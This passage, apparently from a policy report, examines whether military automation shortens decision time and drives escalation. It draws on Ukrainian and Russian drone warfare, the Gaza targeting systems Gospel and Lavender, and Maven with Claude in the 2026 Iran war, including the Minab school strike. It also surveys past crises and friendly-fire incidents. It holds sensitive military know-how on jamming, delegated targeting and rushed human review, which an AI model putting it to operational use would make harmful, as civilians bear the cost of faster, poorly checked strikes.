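Press reports in 2022 credited GIS Arta with cutting the time for a fire mission from 20 minutes to about one. If those reports were right, the best Ukrainian batteries were already very fast early in the war, and much of the later progress came from other units getting closer to that speed. The Russian figures show that times can also rise. Methods that worked for small forces in a confined area in 2015 broke down when Russia tried to use them along a much longer front.

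Flight time also limits how much further the times can fall, because a small FPV drone needs about three minutes to reach a target even in good conditions. In the worked example of a cascade, flights shorter than that still slowed the exchange sharply.

Figures for how long a person takes to approve each strike are harder to find. Delta recorded more than 130,000 confirmed hits in two months of 2025, or about 2,100 a day, but many crews shared that work, so the total can't be used to estimate the time spent on each decision.

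### Jamming and the case for delegation

Jamming has been a more immediate problem for Ukrainian and Russian engineers than reacting faster than the enemy. It drowns a drone's radio link or satellite signal in noise. Russian units place portable jammers with a range of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so a remotely piloted drone tends to lose contact with its pilot in the last seconds of the attack. A drone that has locked on to its target from farther away keeps flying toward it.

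Jamming, including by a drone's own side, can cut its link to the pilot, and so can hills and buildings when the drone flies low. Video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes it hard to hit a moving vehicle. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and CSIS reports that people can learn to use the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day. Speed matters here mostly as the time one pilot needs to correct one drone's course. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) attributes faster-growing demand for new communications, navigation and autonomy to jamming and the changing nature of the fighting.

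Satellite-guided weapons have also become less effective. According to Ukrainian military data in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, the hit rate of the American GMLRS rocket fell from nearly 70 percent in 2022 to about 30 percent in 2023–24, and was often about 8 percent in 2025. Better Russian air defence caused part of that decline, so jamming alone cannot explain it.

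This supports claim C, that competition pushes states to hand decisions to machines, but in a narrower form than the theory suggests. In the delegation game, jamming raises b, the loss from being the side that keeps people in control, because a drone that needs an operator is useless without a link. The harm from accidents and lost control, c, stays fairly low as long as a person has already picked the target. Both armies have delegated where the benefits outweighed the risks, so we can infer little from their choices about whether either would delegate a decision that could widen the war.

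Competition created pressure to overcome jamming, and delegating control to a machine was one of two solutions. The other was to have the drone trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives off no signal to jam and leaves the pilot in control until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70 percent of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

Cables are much less practical over long distances, however. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes Ukrainian attack drones that have a range of 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on targets semi-autonomously. Analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. If machines begin to select targets routinely, they will probably do so first at these distances, where radio links are fragile and there are more civilians than at the front.

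### A fast battlefield and slow escalation

Faster strikes have not sped up the ground war. The Star's *How software is reshaping war* (2026) credits Delta with helping to cut Russian advances to a near standstill, because anything that moves in a zone several miles wide is likely to draw an attack. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find that Russia can increasingly suppress Ukrainian forces from a distance but struggles to turn this into a breakthrough. There are exceptions, such as Ukraine's recapture of 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, a local gain that CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* attributes largely to expanded drone operations.

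Decisions about widening the war have moved much more slowly. Ukraine asked for ATACMS, an American ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres, in 2022. A shorter-range version arrived in October 2023 and the longer-range version the following spring, but Washington did not allow Ukraine to fire it deep into Russia until November 2024. American officials weighed the risk of Russian retaliation against Ukraine's needs for more than two years.

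| Step | Time before it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2024: reports that the US will allow its weapons to be fired into Russia near Kharkiv | 20 days after Russia's offensive there began | Ukraine struck across the border within days |
| 23 and 26 May 2024: Ukrainian drones attack early-warning radars at Armavir and Orsk | Planning time not public | American officials told Kyiv of their concern |
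| 17 November 2024: reports that the US will allow ATACMS strikes inside Russia | About six months after the Kharkiv decision | Ukraine fired on 19 November, and Russia fired a new ballistic missile at Dnipro on 21 November |
| 1 June 2025: Ukrainian drones attack Russian bombers at several air bases | More than 18 months of planning, according to President Zelensky | A large Russian missile and drone attack on 6 June |

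The shortest interval here is the two days between Ukraine's first ATACMS strike into Russia and Russia's launch of the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that carried no nuclear warhead on that occasion. That is quick for a nuclear power, but Moscow had been threatening a response since September. It notified Washington about half an hour before the launch, which reduced the danger that American officers would mistake the missile for a nuclear attack.

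The strikes on the radars at Armavir and Orsk came closest to the escalation feared in a flash war, although automation had little to do with it. The radars are part of Russia's early-warning network for ballistic missiles, and satellite images showed damage at Armavir. Under Russia's published nuclear policy at the time, an attack on a site whose loss would undermine its nuclear retaliation was a possible ground for using nuclear weapons. Ukraine has no nuclear missiles, and a Ukrainian official said that the radars watched Ukrainian military activity. But Moscow could have seen the damage as preparation for an American strike. That misunderstanding could have caused inadvertent escalation with no technology more advanced than a long-range drone.

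Damage to a warning system also reduces decision time, because leaders would learn later of missiles from the direction it covered. Ukraine may therefore have left Russian leaders with fewer minutes to decide in some future crisis, without making any weapon faster. Russia made no visible nuclear response. It still had other radars, satellites and a large surviving arsenal, and by Horowitz's argument that security is a reason for restraint.

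The attack on the bombers involved more automation. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near the air bases. It said drones that lost their signal switched to AI assistance and followed a planned route. Kyiv claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps half of those destroyed. Some of the aircraft could carry nuclear weapons. The drones completed parts of the attack automatically, but people had spent a year and a half preparing it, and Russia's conventional response came five days later.

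### Machines against machines

Drones now attack other drones every day. Interceptors pursue Shaheds, and Russia's Rubicon unit hunts Ukrainian drones as well as their crews. No publicly documented engagement of this kind has widened the war. The interceptors' targets mostly fly a set route and do not fire back, so these encounters lack the back-and-forth that a cascade of escalation needs. This record also fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that people rarely retaliate for the loss of a drone.

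Stray drones have caused more diplomatic trouble than fights between drones. Some have entered the airspace of NATO members such as Poland and Romania, but those governments decided how to respond. The war in Ukraine has so far not supported Claim A, but it has not tested it either, because neither side has given software the authority to answer an attack with a larger one.

For drone crews and local commanders, there is some evidence for claim B, that people still decide but have too little time. A commander who must strike a vehicle before it reaches the trees has minutes at most, while the presidents and ministers who decided on missile ranges had months.

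### One war between the same two armies

Russia and Ukraine have been at full-scale war since February 2022, so a malfunctioning drone could not start a war between them. They had already crossed most of the thresholds that a flash war would cross before either had many AI-guided drones. A commander in this war can lose a dozen drones in a morning without treating it as a significant event, whereas losing one on a tense but peaceful border might prompt an emergency government meeting.

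The two armies have also had years to learn each other's habits. Engineers retrain their software when the enemy changes its camouflage, and crews change frequencies when jamming improves. Scharre worried about systems that meet for the first time, as did Altmann and Sauer. Nuclear deterrence is also lopsided in this war, since Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and its nuclear-armed allies could debate each step without being under attack. A war between China and the United States might allow much less time for learning and debate.

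Ukraine is better evidence of what desperate armies delegate. Ukrainian forces still generally have a person choose the target, despite four years of strong pressure, a shortage of soldiers and, as of early 2025, no formal legal definition of an autonomous weapon. This could change quickly. According to NPR, President Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as next year. If it does, outsiders may learn of it late, because the ministries and companies that would know also want to sell the weapons or reassure allies.

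Other armed forces are already adopting Ukraine's methods. Delta coordinated more than 100 uncrewed vehicles during a NATO exercise in 2025, and Andreasen wants the US Army to license it. He describes an exercise in Germany in which a Ukrainian platoon-sized group, with its drones and shared map, stopped an American armoured brigade. He also recommends settling who has authority before contact with the enemy, so that local commanders can strike as soon as a target appears. That is sensible for an army already at war, but on a border where nobody has fired yet, it would let a junior officer act on a software alert before any government had decided whether there was a war.

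## Software that proposes targets in Gaza and Iran

A Ukrainian drone crew can usually see the vehicle that its software has marked. Israeli forces in Gaza and American forces in Iran have used targeting-support systems at an earlier stage, to help decide which of many thousands of buildings and people to put on a list for bombing. The officer who approves an entry on such a list may see only an image, a label and coordinates. Whether the approval is sound then depends heavily on how good the record is and how long somebody spends checking it.

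### From data to a strike

Targeting software searches data such as satellite images, drone video, radar returns and intercepted phone calls for patterns. Some programs search images for shapes like those of known missile launchers, while others use personal records to score how closely a person's behaviour resembles that of known fighters. Any match above a chosen score becomes a proposed target. An analyst should then check the proposal, a legal adviser should review it, and a commander approves or rejects it. After the strike, new images of the damage go back into the system.

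People choose the score that counts as a match, and a lower one produces more targets and more mistakes. The mistakes can be numerous when real targets are rare. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, of whom 3,000 are fighters. A program that recognises 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will list 2,700 fighters and 970 other people. It is right about nearly 99 percent of the adults, yet about a quarter of the people on its list are not fighters. A commander therefore needs to know what share of the list is wrong, which the program's overall accuracy doesn't show.

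### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has reportedly used two systems to propose targets in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other facilities, and Lavender marks people. The Conversation also describes a third program, Where's Daddy?, which reportedly tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families. Most of what the public knows about how officers used these systems comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, both of which rely on unnamed intelligence sources.

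The earlier one, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared at the end of 2023 and takes its title from a former intelligence officer's description of Gospel. It describes the system as generating targets "almost automatically", far faster than before (passage reproduced in Longreads, 2023). But it also attributes the destruction to policy, reporting that the army had widened its permission to bomb non-military targets and loosened its limits on expected civilian deaths. One source said that officers knew how many civilians a strike on each home would kill. If so, many of those deaths resulted from what commanders were willing to accept, and a more accurate program would not have prevented them.

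In *‘Lavender’* (+972 Magazine, April 2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham cited six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials. They said that the military designed the Lavender software to mark every suspected member of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including the lowest-ranking. They also said that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, whose homes also became possible targets.

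According to Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to find out why the program had chosen a name or look at the intelligence behind it. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was a man. According to the investigation, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

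If those figures are right, checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or a little over four days for five officers working ten hours a day. At half an hour per name, the same officers would need about a year. An error rate of 10 percent across the whole list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Checking whether the target is male would catch only the women among them, and would miss a fighter's brother or a man with the same name as a fighter. The true number of people wrongly marked could be higher or lower, because an error rate found in a sample might not hold for the whole list.

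The Israeli military disputed +972's accounts in a reply to the Guardian, Fortune (2024) reported. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently under international law.

The military and the officers disagree partly about terminology. A database that combines intelligence on suspected fighters and gives officers a list of names does the job of a targeting-support system, whatever the military calls it. The military described its rules for the checks, while the officers described what they said happened, and both descriptions could be accurate. Testimony from six people who say they took part is substantial evidence, but outsiders cannot question them or inspect the records. The 20-second figure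 comes from one person's account of the early weeks, so it is not an average for the whole war.

Later accounts have mostly repeated these claims. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* (2026), a commentary by the academics Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella, cites Israeli intelligence sources for the claim that the two systems allowed up to 100 civilian deaths, and occasionally more, for one suspected fighter. Commanders would have set such a limit, even if a program then applied it. The commentary puts the death toll in Gaza since October 2023 at more than 75,000. It isn't possible to say how many of those deaths resulted from the software, the loosened rules or the rest of the war.

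### Maven Smart System

The main American system is Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became its main industry partner. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the system works, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, used 179 data sources. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target on the user's screen. The user can select the target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result.

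According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, this used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said people once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and only 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same staff could analyse about 33 times as many targets and spend as long on each. So targeting can speed up without making review hastier, if analysts get the time that software saves.

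CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgment, but it gives no error figures. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. That figure covers the software's labels before a person checks them, so accuracy depends heavily on the check.

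The best-known measurement of Maven's speed comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the system in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history.

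The 2,000 people and the 20 people were different teams, about two decades apart, although Jones and Kinsella describe them as one team that shrank. The 2003 cell of 2,000 worked in a real war, while the corps's team of 20 was training on practice targets. Probasco and her team interviewed people who had built and used the system, but left out operational details because the military still uses it. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the 20 people made as few mistakes as the 2,000. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject a target.

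Maven also includes a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS said that language models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. But Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues write in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a March 2026 New York Times report, that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A model that ranks targets can still influence which ones people look at first and how much time they have left for the others.

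In 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and drop terms restricting its use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

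### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, an average of about 460 a day, or about 410 a day after the first day. An Israeli military official told the newspaper that Israel had conducted more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. Five unnamed people said both militaries were using Maven.

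Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools could turn work that had taken hours or days "into seconds". He also said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. CSET traces the statement to Central Command's account on X. Cooper was describing how quickly software sifts through data, and he did not say how long a person spent on each approval.

The first day's total is also a poor measure of how quickly software can find targets. The two militaries had spent "thousands of hours" preparing their lists, according to the Israeli military, and the United States had planned for a possible war with Iran for decades. Planners added hundreds more locations in the weeks before the attack. Many of the first day's targets therefore came from existing lists, and the number of strikes depended partly on how many aircraft and missiles were within range. Maven's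 contribution is probably clearer in the following days, when American forces kept up about 40 percent of the opening pace. Unnamed people familiar with its use told The Washington Post that Maven and Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

### How long a reviewer has

How rushed human review becomes depends on the time available for each check. That time is the total number of minutes reviewers work in a day, divided by the number of targets times the number of checks each target needs. The table assumes 20 reviewers who each spend 12 hours a day only on these checks, or 14,400 minutes in total.

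| Targets | One person checks each | Three people check each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 144 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 460 a day (the American average to 11 March) | 31 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 72 seconds | 24 seconds |

If the cell had to meet the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour with three checks on each target, its reviewers would have about as long as the Israeli officer described. The pace of the Iranian campaign did not require such haste. Central Command also had many more than 20 people to draw on. Barnes and colleagues report that the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at commands like this one. With 200 reviewers, 1,000 targets a day could each get three 48-minute checks.

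Proposing more targets leads to more wrong strikes even when reviewers check them equally well. Suppose that 2 percent of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 90 percent of the mistakes. With 100 proposals a day, about one wrong strike gets through every five days. With 1,000 proposals, two get through every day. If the reviewers are also rushed and catch only 60 percent, eight get through every day, 40 times as many as with 100 proposals.

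Analysts can also check fixed sites before a war starts. If updating one record took two hours, updating the records for 5,500 targets would take 11,000 hours, or 11 days for 100 analysts working ten-hour shifts. The time pressure on the first morning of the war therefore depended on planners' choices in the weeks before and on when the president chose to begin.

### The school in Minab

On that first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 people who died there, 123 of them children. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, and a local prosecutor lowered the toll to 156 in April.

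The school was next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between them, and the school gained three public entrances and a painted sports field. Just Security, which analysed the strike's legality, notes that public satellite images clearly showed the building was civilian.

According to Barnes and colleagues, a preliminary military inquiry found in March that the United States was responsible. Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. Investigators considered whether AI models were to blame, but officials thought this unlikely and suspected ordinary human error. Former military officials cited by Military Times also blamed the people who had fed old data into Maven. The officials who described the inquiry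 to Barnes and colleagues all spoke anonymously.

Later reporting made the use of outdated intelligence look less like an oversight. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Unnamed sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. If this is right, the software correctly warned that the intelligence was outdated and people overrode it, which is the opposite of automation bias.

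In a July 2026 letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that American forces had acted recklessly, because they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building (Reuters, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission also concluded that the school itself was the missiles' intended point of impact (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The US government rejected the report, and by mid-September the Pentagon had not published its own findings.

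These accounts disagree on why the building was targeted. The UN mission reported that American forces believed a senior Iranian commander was there. The Washington Post's sources said someone had identified the building as a factory, or had possibly confused it with a nearby arms depot. Anyone trying to determine whether AI played a part has to choose between these accounts without seeing the target file. If the entry came from an old database, Maven may have only passed on the mistake. Its speed could still matter, because software that turns an old record into coordinates within seconds gives people fewer chances to notice that the record is out of date.

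Even the military may not know whether it used AI in a particular strike. Jones and Kinsella describe an American airstrike that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, but the military has since said that it cannot tell which individual strikes involved AI. Without records of when the military used AI, nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong.

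Having several people approve a target also gives less protection if they all rely on the same information. American targets normally pass through analysts and legal advisers to a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral. If three reviewers each catch 70 percent of mistakes independently, fewer than 3 in 100 mistakes get past all of them. If all three rely on the same outdated record, 30 in 100 may get through. This kind of failure happened without AI in 1999, when the CIA gave US Air Force planners a wrong location taken from old maps. The planners assumed that the agency had verified it, and American bombs killed three Chinese citizens in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A human reviewer needs a source of information other than the one that produced the target, and enough time to use it.

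Gaza and Minab are strong evidence that militaries which want many targets quickly tend to weaken their own checks, and that civilians die as a result. The testimony comes from two different militaries, and the arithmetic explains why this would happen. It is harder to tell how much of the harm software caused, because political leaders were loosening restraints at the same time. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) notes that Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental civilian deaths. Jones and Kinsella write that the Trump administration had almost totally dismantled the military's system for avoiding such deaths, and had sidelined or fired lawyers who advised on targeting.

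### A ready list and the decision to fight

Killing the wrong people faster is a different problem from faster escalation, although one could lead to the other. Jones and Kinsella warn that AI could lower the threshold for going to war, because people review its work more and more passively. A long, ready list of targets might also tempt leaders to go to war by making a quick victory look possible.

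In the first-strike formula, such a list lowers W, the harm from starting an unnecessary war, because leaders who expect to cripple an opponent on the first day will think that harm is small. If W and L, the extra harm from being hit first, were equal and W then fell by half, the threshold for striking would drop from 50 percent to 33 percent. Even an inaccurate list can have this effect if leaders believe in it.

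Target lists also go out of date. If 5 percent of the entries became useless every week, a third would be gone after eight weeks, and a government might feel pressure to attack before its preparations lost their value. Software that keeps the list current would remove that pressure, because the government could wait without losing many targets. Fast targeting could therefore give a cautious government more time, but it could also make an aggressive one more confident.

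A constant supply of new targets could help widen a war that has already begun. Commanders who have hit everything on their list have a natural point at which to stop and decide what to do next. If the software keeps producing targets, that point may never come, and each new batch may contain sites of less military value. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI in warfare, told The Washington Post that the pressure to find more targets increases with the tempo of a war. A campaign could plausibly expand this way, but there is no direct evidence that this happened in Iran.

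The counterargument is that leaders decide when a war starts and how far it goes. American target lists for Iran existed for decades, under several presidents, without causing a war like the one in 2026. The February decision also wasn't a rushed response to an alert. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* reports that in the weeks before the strikes the CIA warned that hardliners could replace Iran's supreme leader, and that American intelligence officials considered Israeli plans to topple the regime "detached from reality". The administration had time to hear these warnings and went ahead. RUSI attributes the administration's optimism partly to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which relatively few people died.

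That reply is mostly convincing about how this war began, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role for the technology. According to reports that CSIS cites, American forces also used Claude in the operation that captured Maduro. If leaders take an easy success as proof that modern forces can win quickly, AI could influence a decision to fight without speeding it up. This is speculative, since the capture would probably have encouraged the White House whatever software the planners had used. Leaders can also give up control of the pace without meaning to. Jones and Kinsella quote the Pentagon's AI strategy as accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officers under that instruction have a reason to work through the target list quickly.

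A targeting mistake could also draw in another country. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade caused a serious dispute between Washington and Beijing but no fighting, and diplomats had weeks to deal with it. A campaign that strikes hundreds of targets a day has more chances to hit a foreign ship, embassy or military adviser, and several such errors could happen before anyone had explained the first.

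Fast targeting probably affects escalation most by frightening the side that expects to be hit. A government that has watched another lose 1,000 sites in a day will raise its estimate of L. That would increase the pressure towards pre-delegation and early strikes that Horowitz described, even if people on both sides still approved every target.

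## Crises and near misses since 2019

Real crises provide the only direct evidence on whether leaders now have too little time to decide, or whether automated systems have begun to trigger one another. For each case, this section describes what happened, which part was automated, how long people had, who decided, and whether the conflict then widened. It uses two older episodes as a baseline, because automation, hurried operators and bad data had combined long before 2019.

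### Petrov and the Patriots

On 26 September 1983, sunlight glinting off high clouds fooled the Soviet satellites that watched for American launches, setting off a false alarm. Stanislav Petrov's job was to pass such warnings up to the people who could order retaliation. He dismissed this one partly because an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him and partly because ground radars showed nothing. He later recalled that 23 minutes passed before he could be sure. The Americans never noticed the alarm, so nothing on their side reacted to it.

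The American Patriot missile battery is a closer precursor to today's systems. It shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, and in automatic mode it fires unless its crew stops it. Hawley, who worked on the system for 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army at first told crews to avoid that mode because the software handled ambiguous cases badly. The Army came to trust the mode after the 1991 Gulf War.

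On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile homing on its radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide, according to *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody was hurt. In this small cascade, the radar's action looked like an attack and drew a real one, but the exchange ended there because both belonged to the same side.

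About a week later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the system on automatic but kept the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still on automatic, one of them fired, and its missile hit the jet, which was flying where the ballistic missile was expected to be. The standby rule was a kind of circuit breaker, and it failed because the order to prepare the launchers also allowed them to fire.

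Hawley counts two friendly-fire shootdowns in 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* includes the F-16 and counts three incidents in 12. Both rates are alarming, though they come from very few engagements. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the Army's process for buying software, which let soldiers comment only when the manufacturer had nearly finished. The Air Force then forbade Patriot crews to fire without its permission. That made friendly aircraft safer, but crews often have too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming.

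### The cases in outline

In the table below, "time" means what the people deciding had before they acted. Governments have not published it for every case.

| Case | What was automated | Time | Who decided | Did the conflict widen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk drone, June 2019 | Much of the drone's flight | Nearly a day | President Trump | No, he called off the strike |
| Flight 752, January 2020 | Radar tracking, missile guidance | Under a minute | One Iranian operator | No, but 176 people died |
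| Indian missile in Pakistan, March 2022 | The missile's flight | About seven minutes | Pakistan's military | No |
| India–Pakistan fighting, May 2025 | Parts of drones and air defence | 15 days before the first strike, minutes per missile | Governments and commanders | Yes, for four days |
| Israel–Iran war, June 2025 | Missile defence, parts of drones | Long planning, about 12 minutes per missile | Governments | Yes, for 12 days |
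| Drones over Poland, September 2025 | The drones' routes | Hours | Polish and allied commanders | No |
| War on Iran, from February 2026 | Missile defence, targeting support | Weeks of planning, then hours | Governments, and Iranian unit commanders | Yes, across the region |
| Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026 | Apparently little | Not public | Probably a Kuwaiti pilot | No |
| F-16 near Hormuz, December 2026 | Not public | Not public | Probably an American pilot | Not by 6 December |

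### Launches that nobody in authority ordered

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq to avenge General Qassem Soleimani, whom an American drone had killed five days earlier. Iranian air-defence crews around Tehran expected cruise missiles in return. One crew detected Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off and fired two missiles at it, killing everyone aboard.

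Iran's accident investigators found that the crew had moved its launcher without realigning the radar, so the airliner's heading appeared more than 100 degrees off. The operator reported a target, but his message never reached his commanders, and he fired without permission. According to the investigators, less than a minute passed between detection and firing. A Revolutionary Guard commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. In 2021, a Canadian government team found no sign that the shootdown was premeditated, but it blamed the Iranian authorities for the conditions that made the mistake possible, including leaving the airspace open on a night when they expected an attack.

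The mistake did not widen the crisis. The countries that lost citizens were not fighting Iran, and President Trump chose not to retaliate for the strike on the bases, which had killed no Americans.

Thirty-two years earlier the American cruiser USS Vincennes had made the reverse mistake, shooting down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard four minutes after it appeared on radar. According to *Machine Failing*, the ship's software correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display had no indicator for changes in altitude, so operators had to work them out in their heads. Air-defence crews had four minutes to decide in 1988, one in 2003 and less than one in 2020. These three cases involved different aircraft at different distances, so they do not establish a trend, but it is hard to blame recent AI for very short decision times in air defence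 when crews faced them decades ago.

On 9 March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew for about seven minutes and came down near Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody. Pakistan did not fire back. Its military said it had tracked the missile throughout. India took two days to acknowledge the launch and attributed it to a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for not following procedure.

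India and Pakistan were calm in 2022, so p, the probability in the first-strike formula that the other side is about to attack, was low. A single missile did not raise it enough for Pakistan to act. Had the same missile landed on the night of 9 May 2025, during an air war, Pakistani officers would have had little reason to think it was an accident. Automatic retaliation for any incoming missile would have removed the judgment that kept the 2022 incident small.

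### When the loss is only a drone

Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz on 20 June 2019. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries for that night. By his own account, he asked how many people would die, was given an estimate of 150, and called off the attack ten minutes before it was due because he considered that toll out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. American cyber forces reportedly attacked the Guard's missile-control computers instead.

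The ten minutes came at the end of nearly a day of deliberation, so the decision was not made at machine speed. Trump also had time to consider that an Iranian officer might have fired by mistake. An Iranian commander said his forces could have hit a crewed American patrol aircraft nearby but chose not to. If that is true, neither side was willing to attack a human crew.

About 20 Russian drones entered Poland during the night of 9 September 2025, many of them apparently unarmed decoys. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down up to four, the first time that NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. A missile from a Polish fighter apparently caused the worst damage to a house. The Polish government called the incursion deliberate. Russia denied having aimed at Poland, while Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course. Poland asked for formal consultations with its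 allies, and NATO moved more aircraft east.

The intrusions lasted about seven hours, which gave commanders time to follow the drones and talk to allies. NATO never had to settle whether the incursion was an accident, because its response suited either explanation. It could hardly have left that question open if 20 crewed Russian bombers had flown the same routes. But Russia would be unlikely to send 20 bombers over Poland by mistake or as a probe, so drones probably make incidents more frequent as well as calmer, as Lin-Greenberg expected.

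The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the 2026 war by early October, 49 of them drones, including at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers. Enemy fire brought down only a few crewed aircraft in flight, among them an F-15E and an A-10 in April and an Apache helicopter in June. The United States responded to the loss of the Apache with a wave of strikes, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*, even though a drone boat had rescued the crew.

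This pattern weakly supports the findings of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, in which teams retaliated for crewed aircraft but not for drones. Many of the Reapers probably fell in weeks when American aircraft were already bombing Iran, so nobody can know how the United States would have responded to each loss in peacetime. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, points out that American forces have also struck Iranian air defences after attacks that only targeted their aircraft. A better test would match every American strike to its trigger.

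### Short warning in 2025

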